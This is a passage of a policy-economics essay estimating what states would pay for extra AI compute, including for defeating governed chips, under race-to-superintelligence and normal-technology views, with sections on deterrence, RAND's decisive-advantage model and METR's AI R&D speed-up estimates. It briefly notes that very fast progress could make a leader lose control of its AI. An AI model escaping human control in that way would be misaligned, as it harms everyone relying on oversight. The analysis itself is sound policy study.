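Politicians and companies also use the language of a race with China to promote other goals. When the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios defended an overhaul of American research before a House committee in July 2026, Republican members repeatedly presented his AI programme, the Genesis Mission, as essential to staying ahead of China. According to ChinaTechNews's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to the programme. That is about half of what Anthropic spends on compute each quarter, and it would be a tiny amount for a government that thought the outcome would decide who rules the world. Companies use the same language to oppose regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's warning that copyright restrictions would hurt America's chances against China.

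Speakers also use this formula for other technologies. In 2025 the commission wrote that "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" would control the encryption of the digital economy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Because the formula is applied to both technologies, its use is weak evidence of what speakers expect from either.

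The kind of advantage that officials describe is more informative. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) is closer to the normal-technology view than its opening suggests. It begins, much like the 2024 report, with a contest that will "shape the global balance of power for decades", but it attributes much of China's strength to cheap, openly available models that spread through factories, logistics networks and robotics. A country builds up that kind of advantage through use, and there is no point after which rivals can't respond.

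Race language alone is weak evidence that a government would pay the prices in the worked example, though the officials who use it may be sincere. A politician can believe in a decisive advantage and also want a research budget. Race language can also lead a rival to conclude that it has to race too, even if the speaker doesn't believe in a decisive advantage.

### Why being first may not be enough

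For much of their paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI would be a mistake even if it could give its owner a decisive advantage. They then question whether the first state to build it would gain that advantage.

They first argue that the size of the lead matters. If AI passes through a series of capability levels, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. They also cite Ding and Dafoe, who judge from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. If military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, a state with a better AI model still has to wait for factories to build them.

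The best reply is that a small lead might grow. If AI does the research, a state could get from level 16 to level 30 while its rival was still at 15. But the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic is far less than the 10 to 100 times in Kokotajlo's argument, and a rival's research can speed up too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very fast progress makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state has the advantage.

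Mateusz objects that the stronger side often fails to get what it wants, even with an enormous lead. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not achieve its political aims in any of them. Iraq is evidence for both sides of the debate, because the 1991 war showed that better technology can destroy an army, while the years after 2003 showed that destroying an army doesn't give the winner control of the country. A state that only wanted to disarm a rival and close the rival's AI laboratories might not need to govern the country, but someone would have to keep the laboratories closed.

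Theft could also shrink the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three. A rival that steals the leader's finished model catches up immediately. Even without stealing it, a rival can close part of the gap by training its own model on the answers of a model the leader sells access to. But the leader might use AI to improve its security, and a thief who cannot improve on the stolen model soon falls behind again.

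Theft of methods makes the leader's advantage less secure, but it can make extra chips more valuable to the thief. Suppose the distant follower's rival has five times as much compute and methods that make each of its chips three times as productive. In a contest with a sharpness of 4 and a $10 trillion prize, 200,000 extra chips are worth only about $92 million to the follower. If it steals the methods, the same chips are worth $7.4 billion, because the gap it has to overcome shrinks from fifteenfold to fivefold. Designers of governed chips therefore can't treat stolen models and unlocked compute as separate problems.

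### Sabotage and deterrence

A state that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to stop its rival, by cyberattack or even a missile strike on a data centre. In the contest formula, only the ratio between the two sides' compute matters, so disabling a rival's chips can help as much as adding one's own. The follower, with 2 million H100-equivalents, could gain as much by disabling about 909,000 of its rival's 10 million as by unlocking 200,000 more. If sabotage were cheap and the rival didn't retaliate, states would have less reason to spend money on governed chips.

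In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a deterrence policy based on this threat. They accept that superintelligence could bring dominance and, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, compare a nation that alone possessed it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they conclude that rivals would not let any state get that far. Each state would be ready to derail a rival's most advanced project, through covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes. If every state knows this, none gains by trying to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction.

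Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence may provide extra time but doubt that it can last. Better chips and methods would eventually let a state train dangerous systems without a huge data centre that rivals could attack. Projects might also become so well protected that only missiles could stop them, and a mistaken report of a secret project could then start a war. Deterrence also works only if a government believes its rivals will carry out their threat, and they will do so only if they take the stakes seriously.

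If deterrence stopped every attempt to gain decisive power, extra compute wouldn't help any state win that prize, and the chips would be worth only what they could earn in ordinary uses. If it stopped half of all attempts, the prize's expected value would fall by half.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the choice between racing and holding back in a table of payoffs, where higher numbers are better. They then change the payoffs to account for the extra risks of a race and the doubts about a decisive advantage. The state's payoffs and these changes are below.

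| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the original numbers, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. With the revised numbers, the state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is correct in the strict sense, but a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back still does better on average by racing. Their case therefore depends on their further claim that a state which holds back makes its rival much less likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

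### What the belief does to the price of chips

In the contest formula, belief in a decisive advantage has three parts. The prize is large because the winner can dominate the loser, the contest is sharp because a small lead can grow, and there is a deadline because nobody can catch up once the winner has locked in its lead. The table shows how the first two affect the value of the 200,000 extra chips in the worked example.

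| Belief | Equal rival | Rival five times larger |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion prize, sharpness 1 | $24 billion | $14 billion |
| $10 trillion prize, sharpness 1 | $238 billion | $137 billion |
| $1 trillion prize, sharpness 4 | $94 billion | $0.7 billion |
| $10 trillion prize, sharpness 4 | $942 billion | $7.4 billion |

A distant follower that comes to believe in both the larger prize and the sharper contest values the chips at $7.4 billion instead of $14 billion, because the sharper contest lowers their value by more than the larger prize raises it. However desperate it is to avoid losing, it might see stealing models, sabotaging the leader or negotiating a treaty as better uses of its money.

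The cost of any substitute route still caps the attack budget. If 200,000 H100-equivalents are for sale through a third country for $12 billion, the state with an equal rival has an attack budget of $12 billion, whichever row of the table describes its beliefs.

A deadline can rule out buying chips as an alternative to unlocking restricted ones. Suppose the state expects the contest to end in a year, buying chips would take 18 months, and defeating the restrictions would take six. The purchased chips would arrive too late, but the unlocked chips would run for half the year and add about 5% to the computing the state can do before the contest ends. With a $10 trillion prize and a sharpness of 4, this is worth about $486 billion to the state with an equal rival, so the deadline raises its attack budget from $12 billion to about $486 billion. For the distant follower it is worth only $3.4 billion,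 so the deadline lowers its budget from $7.4 billion to $3.4 billion.

For a state near the front, the deadline has the most effect on the attack budget, because a large prize and a sharp contest raise that budget only when other ways of getting compute are too slow. For a state far behind, the sharpness of the contest has the most effect, and a sharper contest lowers the budget.

With a deadline this close, neither state should pay anything on account of the race to defeat the restrictions if doing so would take more than a year. Aschenbrenner gave a date, writing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", but the slogan "winning the race" doesn't include one. A government that believes the winner will gain decisive power, but expects the race to last another ten years, has time to build its own chip factories.

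## The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect a moment when someone wins the AI contest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform economies and societies over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff and see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They present this as the median outcome and don't claim certainty.

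If they are right, extra chips are worth roughly what they cost to buy.

### Why better models take time to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor describe several steps between a better model and wealth or power, which people who talk of a race tend to overlook. The first step, invention, produces a new method, such as the large language model, and is the only step that better models directly speed up. Innovation then turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in, an example from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank. Then people start using the product, and eventually organisations and laws change to make good use of it.

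The later steps take much longer in some fields than in others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, programmers adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years, because regulators have to approve them and hospitals have to train their staff.

Speeding up one step of a process helps less when the other steps stay slow. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and six years to test on patients. AI that made discovery ten times faster would cut the total from ten years to 6.4, and even instantaneous discovery would cut it only to six. Factories faced a similar obstacle when they adopted electricity. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own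 motor and rearranged the building around the work.

In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the same two authors, restated their argument. It argued that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design. Its example was American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm in the delay. The guide also denied that the two had predicted a stall in AI progress, and said that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

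They did say that one development, AI that improves itself, would make them more likely to be wrong. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, but by November 2026 they were treating it as something to monitor. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI can do open-ended AI research. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the overall pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

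One objection is that slow change so far does not show that AI resembles electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the original essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the debate, describes the hope that advanced AI could learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. That would shorten some delays, such as retraining staff, more than others, such as clinical trials, where researchers still have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

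### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about rivalry between states. He studies general-purpose technologies, the few inventions, such as electricity and the computer, that become useful in almost every industry. *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023) introduces an interview with him on why the spread of these technologies drives long-run productivity growth and, through it, the competition between great powers. Ding tests this argument on three industrial revolutions in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

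Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the dominant economy. Ding credits America's large supply of mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan's lead in consumer electronics and memory chips would make it the next economic superpower. Japan didn't overtake the United States, which trained far more people to put computers to use across the economy.

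Three revolutions are a small sample, and none involved a technology that could do research. But the history does weaken the inference that the first country to invent a technology will become dominant. It also suggests that engineers and managers who know how to use AI may be scarcer than chips, in which case extra compute would do little for a country without them. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding described China as still a fast follower in AI. He saw that as a reason to doubt that China was about to overtake the United States, but by his own theory, a fast follower that spreads AI well could gain more than the inventor.

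### What 200,000 extra chips are worth

On the normal-technology view, a chip is worth the income or public service it yields. A company might use it to sell AI services, and a government might use it for weather forecasts or medical research. Owners will use their first chips for the most valuable work, so each additional chip does something a little less useful.

This makes the market price of extra chips a reasonable first estimate of their value to the state, even if we don't know what the state does with them. If chips cost $30,000 each and the state can buy as many as it likes, it should keep buying until one more is worth only $30,000 to it. Suppose it stopped at 2 million H100-equivalents, the stock in the worked example. The next 200,000 must then be worth slightly less than $30,000 each, or just under $6 billion in total.

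A state under export controls may have stopped because nobody would sell it more, and its next chip is then worth more than the market price. To see how much more, suppose that the total benefit grows with the square root of the number of chips, so that four times as many chips do twice as much good. If the state would have bought D chips at $30,000 each, its gain from going from 2 million to 2.2 million is

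$60,000 × √D × (√2,200,000 − √2,000,000)

| Chips the state would buy at $30,000 each | Value of 200,000 extra chips |
|---|---|
| 2 million, all of which it has | $5.9 billion |
| 4 million | $8.3 billion |
| 8 million | $11.7 billion |

Even a state with only a quarter of the chips it wants values additional chips at about twice their market price. In the contest with a $10 trillion prize, a state evenly matched with its rival values the same chips at between $238 billion and $942 billion.

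Delay also costs a state much less when nobody is about to win. Suppose each chip earns $8,000 a year after electricity and other running costs. Over four years, discounted at 5%, that comes to about $28,000, close to the purchase price. A state that has to wait 18 months for its chips loses $12,000 in earnings per chip, or $2.4 billion on 200,000 chips. When the state believed that a rival would win within a year, a similar wait raised its attack budget from $12 billion to about $486 billion.

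Governed chips are still at risk from a state that holds the normal-technology view. At the costs assumed earlier, unlocking 200,000 H100s would cost $2 billion. A state that values the result at $6 billion should unlock them unless it has a cheaper way to get the compute.

The prospect of future trade may restrain a state more than the difficulty of the attack does. A state that expects to buy chips for decades has a lot to lose if its supplier finds out. If the supplier's response made the state's next 2 million chips 20% more expensive, the state would lose $12 billion, twice what it gained from the attack. A state that expected to win permanently next year wouldn't care about those later purchases.

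### Whether Beijing holds this view

China's main AI policy is about adoption. Premier Li Qiang introduced the "AI Plus" initiative in March 2024. Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition* summarises the targets that the State Council, China's cabinet, set for it in August 2025. Adoption of smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China should fully enter an "intelligent economy" by 2035. Governments that expect a decisive win within a few years don't usually make ten-year plans for putting AI into factories and hospitals. But China may meet the adoption targets without benefiting much, since a phone with an AI assistant presumably counts as adopted even if its owner works no differently.

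Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) says they want a general-purpose technology that improves many industries, and that Chinese developers focus on making models efficient, getting them widely used and building them into physical products such as robots. A JPMorganChase analysis also says that America is betting on the most capable models, while China is betting on adoption and scale.

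China's lower spending on AI fits this account. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chinese companies have less capital, and export controls restrict what they can buy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese approach partly to necessity, so low spending isn't clear evidence of low ambition. Better evidence is that China's emphasis on integrating AI into industry predates the export controls. Chan traces it to a 2017 national plan, five years before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips. Beijing has also limited imports of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell, which would be odd if it thought compute would soon be decisive.

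Some powerful people in China do want more than adoption. The Brookings commentary names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who talk about AGI. In September 2025, Wu told Alibaba's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase is the usual translation of AGI, but it can also mean the kind of general-purpose AI that AI Plus promotes.

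China's chip programme is just as hard to interpret. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls. A government could want its own chip industry because it expects a race to superintelligence, or because a foreign supplier has already cut it off.

Paul Triolo, in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), thought that officials in Beijing knew of the American argument about decisive strategic advantage but probably hadn't thought through its implications. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That could change, and the economist Diana Choyleva argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* (2026) that China can pursue frontier AI while deploying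 AI widely.

The public evidence supports the normal-technology reading of Beijing's policy better than any other, but it can't rule out that a minority of top leaders believe in a decisive win, and even a small chance of such a win can greatly raise the value of compute. Suppose a government values the 200,000 chips at $6 billion for ordinary uses and sees a 5% chance of a winner-take-all contest with a $10 trillion prize. If its rival has five times as much compute and the contest's sharpness is 1, that 5% chance adds about $7 billion, more than doubling the chips' value. If the two have equal compute and the sharpness is 4, it adds $47 billion. If the government is far behind and the sharpness is 4, it adds less than half a billion dollars.

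### Famous proofs and an ordinary economy

By late 2026 AI had become more capable than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. In November an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

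The economy had looked much less unusual that spring. In a May 2026 essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. In April, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* had also noted that AI had not affected the economy as a whole.

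People who see AI as a normal technology can say they predicted this combination. A proof requires no customers, regulators or retrained staff, and a computer can check every step. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Even software, where AI spread fastest, fits the normal-technology view. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they ship software only moderately faster, and the improvement for users is unclear.

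Those who expect superintelligence can reply that economic statistics would not give an early warning of it. Firms that adopt a new technology first spend time learning and reorganising, which costs money before it produces anything. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate or dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything testable, including making better AI. If he is right, recent figures for output per hour are little help in predicting how capable next year's models will be.

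The adoption figures are just as ambiguous. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a survey in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the share who used a personal computer three years after its introduction. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay put this use at only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, productivity across the economy would rise by only 0.1% to 0.9%. Ordinary variation in productivity growth could easily hide such a gain. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses has grown by about 2% a year on average since the late 1940s, but it grew by only about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

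Access to a tool is also weak evidence of how people use it. The 2025 guide reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds large differences between firms in how many employees use ChatGPT and for what, and warns against treating rapid adoption as an immediate productivity gain. But use of reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to reason. This supports the other side, because it suggests that the earlier low use was due partly to a badly designed menu and not just to slow-changing habits.

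The philosopher Dan Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that their best arguments concern the speed and scale of AI's effects and don't refute the direction. That seems right, so another breakthrough or year of ordinary growth shouldn't change anyone's view much. Several years of 5% productivity growth would be strong evidence against the normal-technology view, and another decade at 2% would be strong evidence for it.

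To value today's chips, a state only needs to predict the next few years, because a chip is useful for perhaps four years before newer ones overtake it. If nobody gains a decisive lead in that time, today's stock is worth about $6 billion, even if AI transforms everything in the 2040s.

### A normal technology can still win wars

Railways and radios were normal technologies, and both changed how armies fought. Computers and sensors did too, and they had spread gradually before the coalition used them to defeat Iraq in 1991, Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead. A state can therefore lose a war by adopting a technology slowly, even if it would not lose one by inventing the technology a few months late.

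Some military uses also avoid the delays that the economic argument depends on. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is slow. For example, a small team doesn't need a regulator's approval to use AI to find flaws in a rival's software. For these cases, their argument depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and how well a society can prepare. They also think states can match the most advanced capabilities within months, which would make an attacker's advantage brief.

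Drones and missile defences, by contrast, have to be procured and built, and people have to be trained to use them. Nuclear weapons also limit what these systems can achieve. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect a nuclear deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

High military value doesn't necessarily raise what a state will pay for extra chips. Suppose the armed forces need 50,000 H100-equivalents for cyberattacks and planning, and value them at $1 million each. A state with 2 million chips can take those 50,000 from its least important civilian work, where each is worth about $30,000. If it bought another 200,000, they would still go to civilian work and be worth about $6 billion in total. Military demand would raise that value substantially only if it could absorb a large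 part of the national stock.

War could also raise the value of the extra chips by cutting off imports, since the state could no longer replace a chip for $30,000. Suppose the chips would be worth three times as much in such a war. A 10% chance of one during their working life would raise their expected value from $6 billion to $7.2 billion, and a 50% chance would raise it to $12 billion.

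## RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

Technological leads have usually faded. Other countries eventually copied Britain's machinery and America's semiconductors, and people who hold the normal-technology view expect the same of AI. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an AI lead would grow instead. The report defines a decisive economic advantage as an economic lead that reinforces itself until followers can no longer catch up. Such a lead doesn't require military superiority, and Sytsma doesn't claim that the leader could force anyone to obey.

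Whether an economic lead grows or fades affects how much a government should pay to get compute quickly. Chips that work today are worth more than the same chips in five years if leads grow, but the government can wait if they fade.

### How a lead feeds on itself

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely they use it) and hardware (how much computing capacity they have to run it on). Some versions also track a gap in ordinary capital, such as factories and machines.

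In RAND's model, better AI can do more jobs, so the leader deploys more of it. Deployment produces data and experience, which improve the AI further. Better AI and wider deployment both raise the leader's income, and part of that income pays for more hardware, which allows still more deployment. The gaps between leader and follower also tend to close, because the follower copies the leader's methods and the leader runs out of easy places to use AI.

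Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means they are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Doubling a gap therefore turns a tenfold lead into a hundredfold one. If T, D, H and K are the gaps in technology, deployment, hardware and capital, the income gap is

Y = 0.3 × K + 0.7 × (T + D)

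Once any initial head start has worn off, the first three gaps change each year as follows:

change in T = λ₁ × T + β × D

change in D = ρ × T + λ₂ × D − τ × (D − H)

change in H = μ × Y + λ₃ × H

The term with τ applies only when D is larger than H, that is, when the leader lacks the hardware to support its lead in deployment. In that case the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so H replaces D in the first equation and in the formula for income.

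β is how much deployment improves technology, ρ is how much better technology increases deployment, and μ is how much income adds to hardware. Each λ describes what a gap does by itself. At λ₁ = −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves about every five years. Sytsma keeps λ₂ and λ₃ negative but lets λ₁ be positive, in which case the leader's better AI helps it build still better AI and the gap widens unaided. The report labels every positive λ₁ an intelligence explosion, although at λ₁ = 0.01 the gap would take about 70 years to double by itself.

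### When a lead fades and when it grows

The model has four cases, depending on whether hardware limits deployment and how quickly investment in ordinary capital responds to higher productivity.

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware is short |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds quickly | Technology and deployment can reinforce each other | Income can pay for hardware, which improves technology |
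| Investment responds slowly | The same, but the income gap takes longer to open | The same, with a further delay |

With plentiful hardware, a lead fades only if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and

λ₁ × λ₂ > β × ρ

The left side is how strongly the two gaps close by themselves, and the right side is how strongly each widens the other. If hardware is short and investment responds quickly, λ₁ + λ₃ + μ has to be negative and the second condition becomes

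λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ) > β × μ

One of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios sets all three λs to −0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05. When hardware is plentiful, λ₁ × λ₂ is 0.0225, well below β × ρ at 0.08, so the lead grows and the gaps eventually double about every five years. When hardware is short, the corresponding figures are 0.015 and 0.010, so the lead fades instead of growing, though it takes about 32 years to halve.

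### How often a lead becomes enormous

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. β and ρ varied from 0 to 1, and μ from 0.003 to 0.1, which is meant to represent spending 0.3% to 10% of national income a year on AI infrastructure. The leader's head start varied from three months to two years.

A run counts as a DEA-100 if the lead is self-reinforcing and the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for all 20 years. If it then spent 10% of its income on hardware, its annual hardware spending would be ten times the follower's national income.

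| Head start | DEA-100 share, quick investment | DEA-100 share, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Overall, the lead reached 100-fold in about half the runs. It faded in about 21%, and in the other 28% or so it was growing but still short of 100-fold. In those runs the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, so a lead can be self-reinforcing without being large. A longer head start made 100-fold leads more common but hardly changed how often leads faded.

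The share of runs that became DEA-100s, about one half, depends heavily on the range for λ₁, which Sytsma drew evenly between −0.30 and 0.50. About 62.5% of draws should be positive, and given the report's ranges for the other parameters, any positive λ₁ makes the lead grow. Of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λ₁, 1,942 (about 78%) became DEA-100s, compared with 82 of the roughly 1,500 others (about 5.5%). For somebody who is sure that AI won't make leads in AI research self-reinforcing, the relevant figure is 5.5%.

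In 80 of those 82 runs, the main driver was income reinvested in hardware. Growing deployment usually ran short of hardware, so technology and deployment reinforced each other without a shortage in only two runs. Sytsma's shorter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with a positive λ₁ and 14.5 years without. Some runs with a positive λ₁ reached the gap in three years.

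### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Sytsma derived the upper limit for λ₁ from estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They judged that recent software progress was equivalent to doubling compute every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and that automating AI research could make it three to six times faster. Sytsma used a fourfold speed-up and assumed that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. That gives 1.4 × (4 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down to 0.5.

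The best evidence of an actual speed-up is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

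Anthropic had been more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company published a report putting the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In an unpublished version, Anthropic's best guess was slightly under 2. The company suspected that even this was too high, but called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

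By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of the work. But on November 29 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

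Both statements could be true, because AI might contribute more to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, for example if improvements are getting harder to find. The October report deserves more weight because it addresses the overall pace, while the interview is about what helped the lab. A company also has reasons to play down acceleration in a safety report and to emphasize it in an interview about its success.

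METR tentatively estimates a twofold speed-up, with 80% of the increase due to AI. In Sytsma's formula, that gives a λ₁ of about 0.14, which would double the technology gap every five years. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, λ₁ is below 0.09. If there is no speed-up, as Google found, AI's contribution to λ₁ would be zero, and copying by rivals would make λ₁ negative.

These conversions are shaky because the formula calculates how fast a leader would pull ahead, while the model multiplies λ₁ by the size of the existing gap. METR's data show that Anthropic is moving faster, but not that a larger lead makes it pull away from its rivals faster.

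If every laboratory speeds up, the leader may gain nothing. Epoch AI, a research group, found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures combined, but found no acceleration on a fourth. Laboratories can also catch up quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's model of that name a score of 53 in September, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous non-Flash model. But Google is one of the world's richest companies and can buy the chips it needs, so its recovery is weak evidence that a follower under export controls could catch up.

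Some evidence also supports the slower loop from income to hardware. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue gives companies more money for compute, but this would widen a national lead only if companies in rival countries couldn't raise similar sums.

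### Compute now or compute later

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. In the simulations, "full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, and "ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how many DEA-100s each policy prevented within the 20 years.

| Policy and strength | λ₁ positive | λ₁ negative |
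|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

With a positive λ₁, strong denial prevented about 25% of DEA-100s if it began early, roughly twice as many as if it began at a fivefold gap. Early action works better because it changes the gap while it is small, before it compounds. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but that seems too strong for runs with a negative λ₁. In those runs, strong denial that began at a fivefold gap still prevented 92.8% of DEA-100s, so starting sooner could add little.

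The same reasoning applies to a follower that unlocks governed chips, which adds to its own hardware instead of restricting the leader's, because the model includes only the gap between them. To see how changes in the gap over time affect W, the value of extra compute, suppose that compute represents each state's whole position, that the gap doubles every five years, and that the $10 trillion contest ends in ten years with a sharpness of 1. Ten per cent more compute today then changes the final gap four times as much as 10% more at the end. The table compares this with a case in which the gap halves every five years. It does not discount future gains.

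| When 10% more compute arrives | Gaps double, equal rival | Gaps double, rival five times larger | Gaps halve, equal rival | Gaps halve, rival five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $942 billion | $7.4 billion | $60 billion | $57 billion |
| In five years | $475 billion | $3.3 billion | $119 billion | $115 billion |
| In ten years | $238 billion | $1.6 billion | $238 billion | $231 billion |

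If gaps between rivals grow, a percentage increase in compute today is worth at least four times as much as the same increase in ten years. If gaps fade, waiting is better, because most of today's advantage will have disappeared before the contest ends. Early action is valuable to a follower that is still close, but a follower facing a fivefold lead would pay far less for chips today if it believed that gaps grow, because that lead would become 625-fold by the end.

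A growing gap also makes slow substitutes less attractive. If the state with an equal rival had to wait 18 months for purchased chips, it would lose about $174 billion of the value of having them today, compared with $2.4 billion on the normal-technology view. It could rationally spend up to about $174 billion more on an attack that worked immediately than on the purchase. For the distant follower, the difference is only about $1.6 billion.

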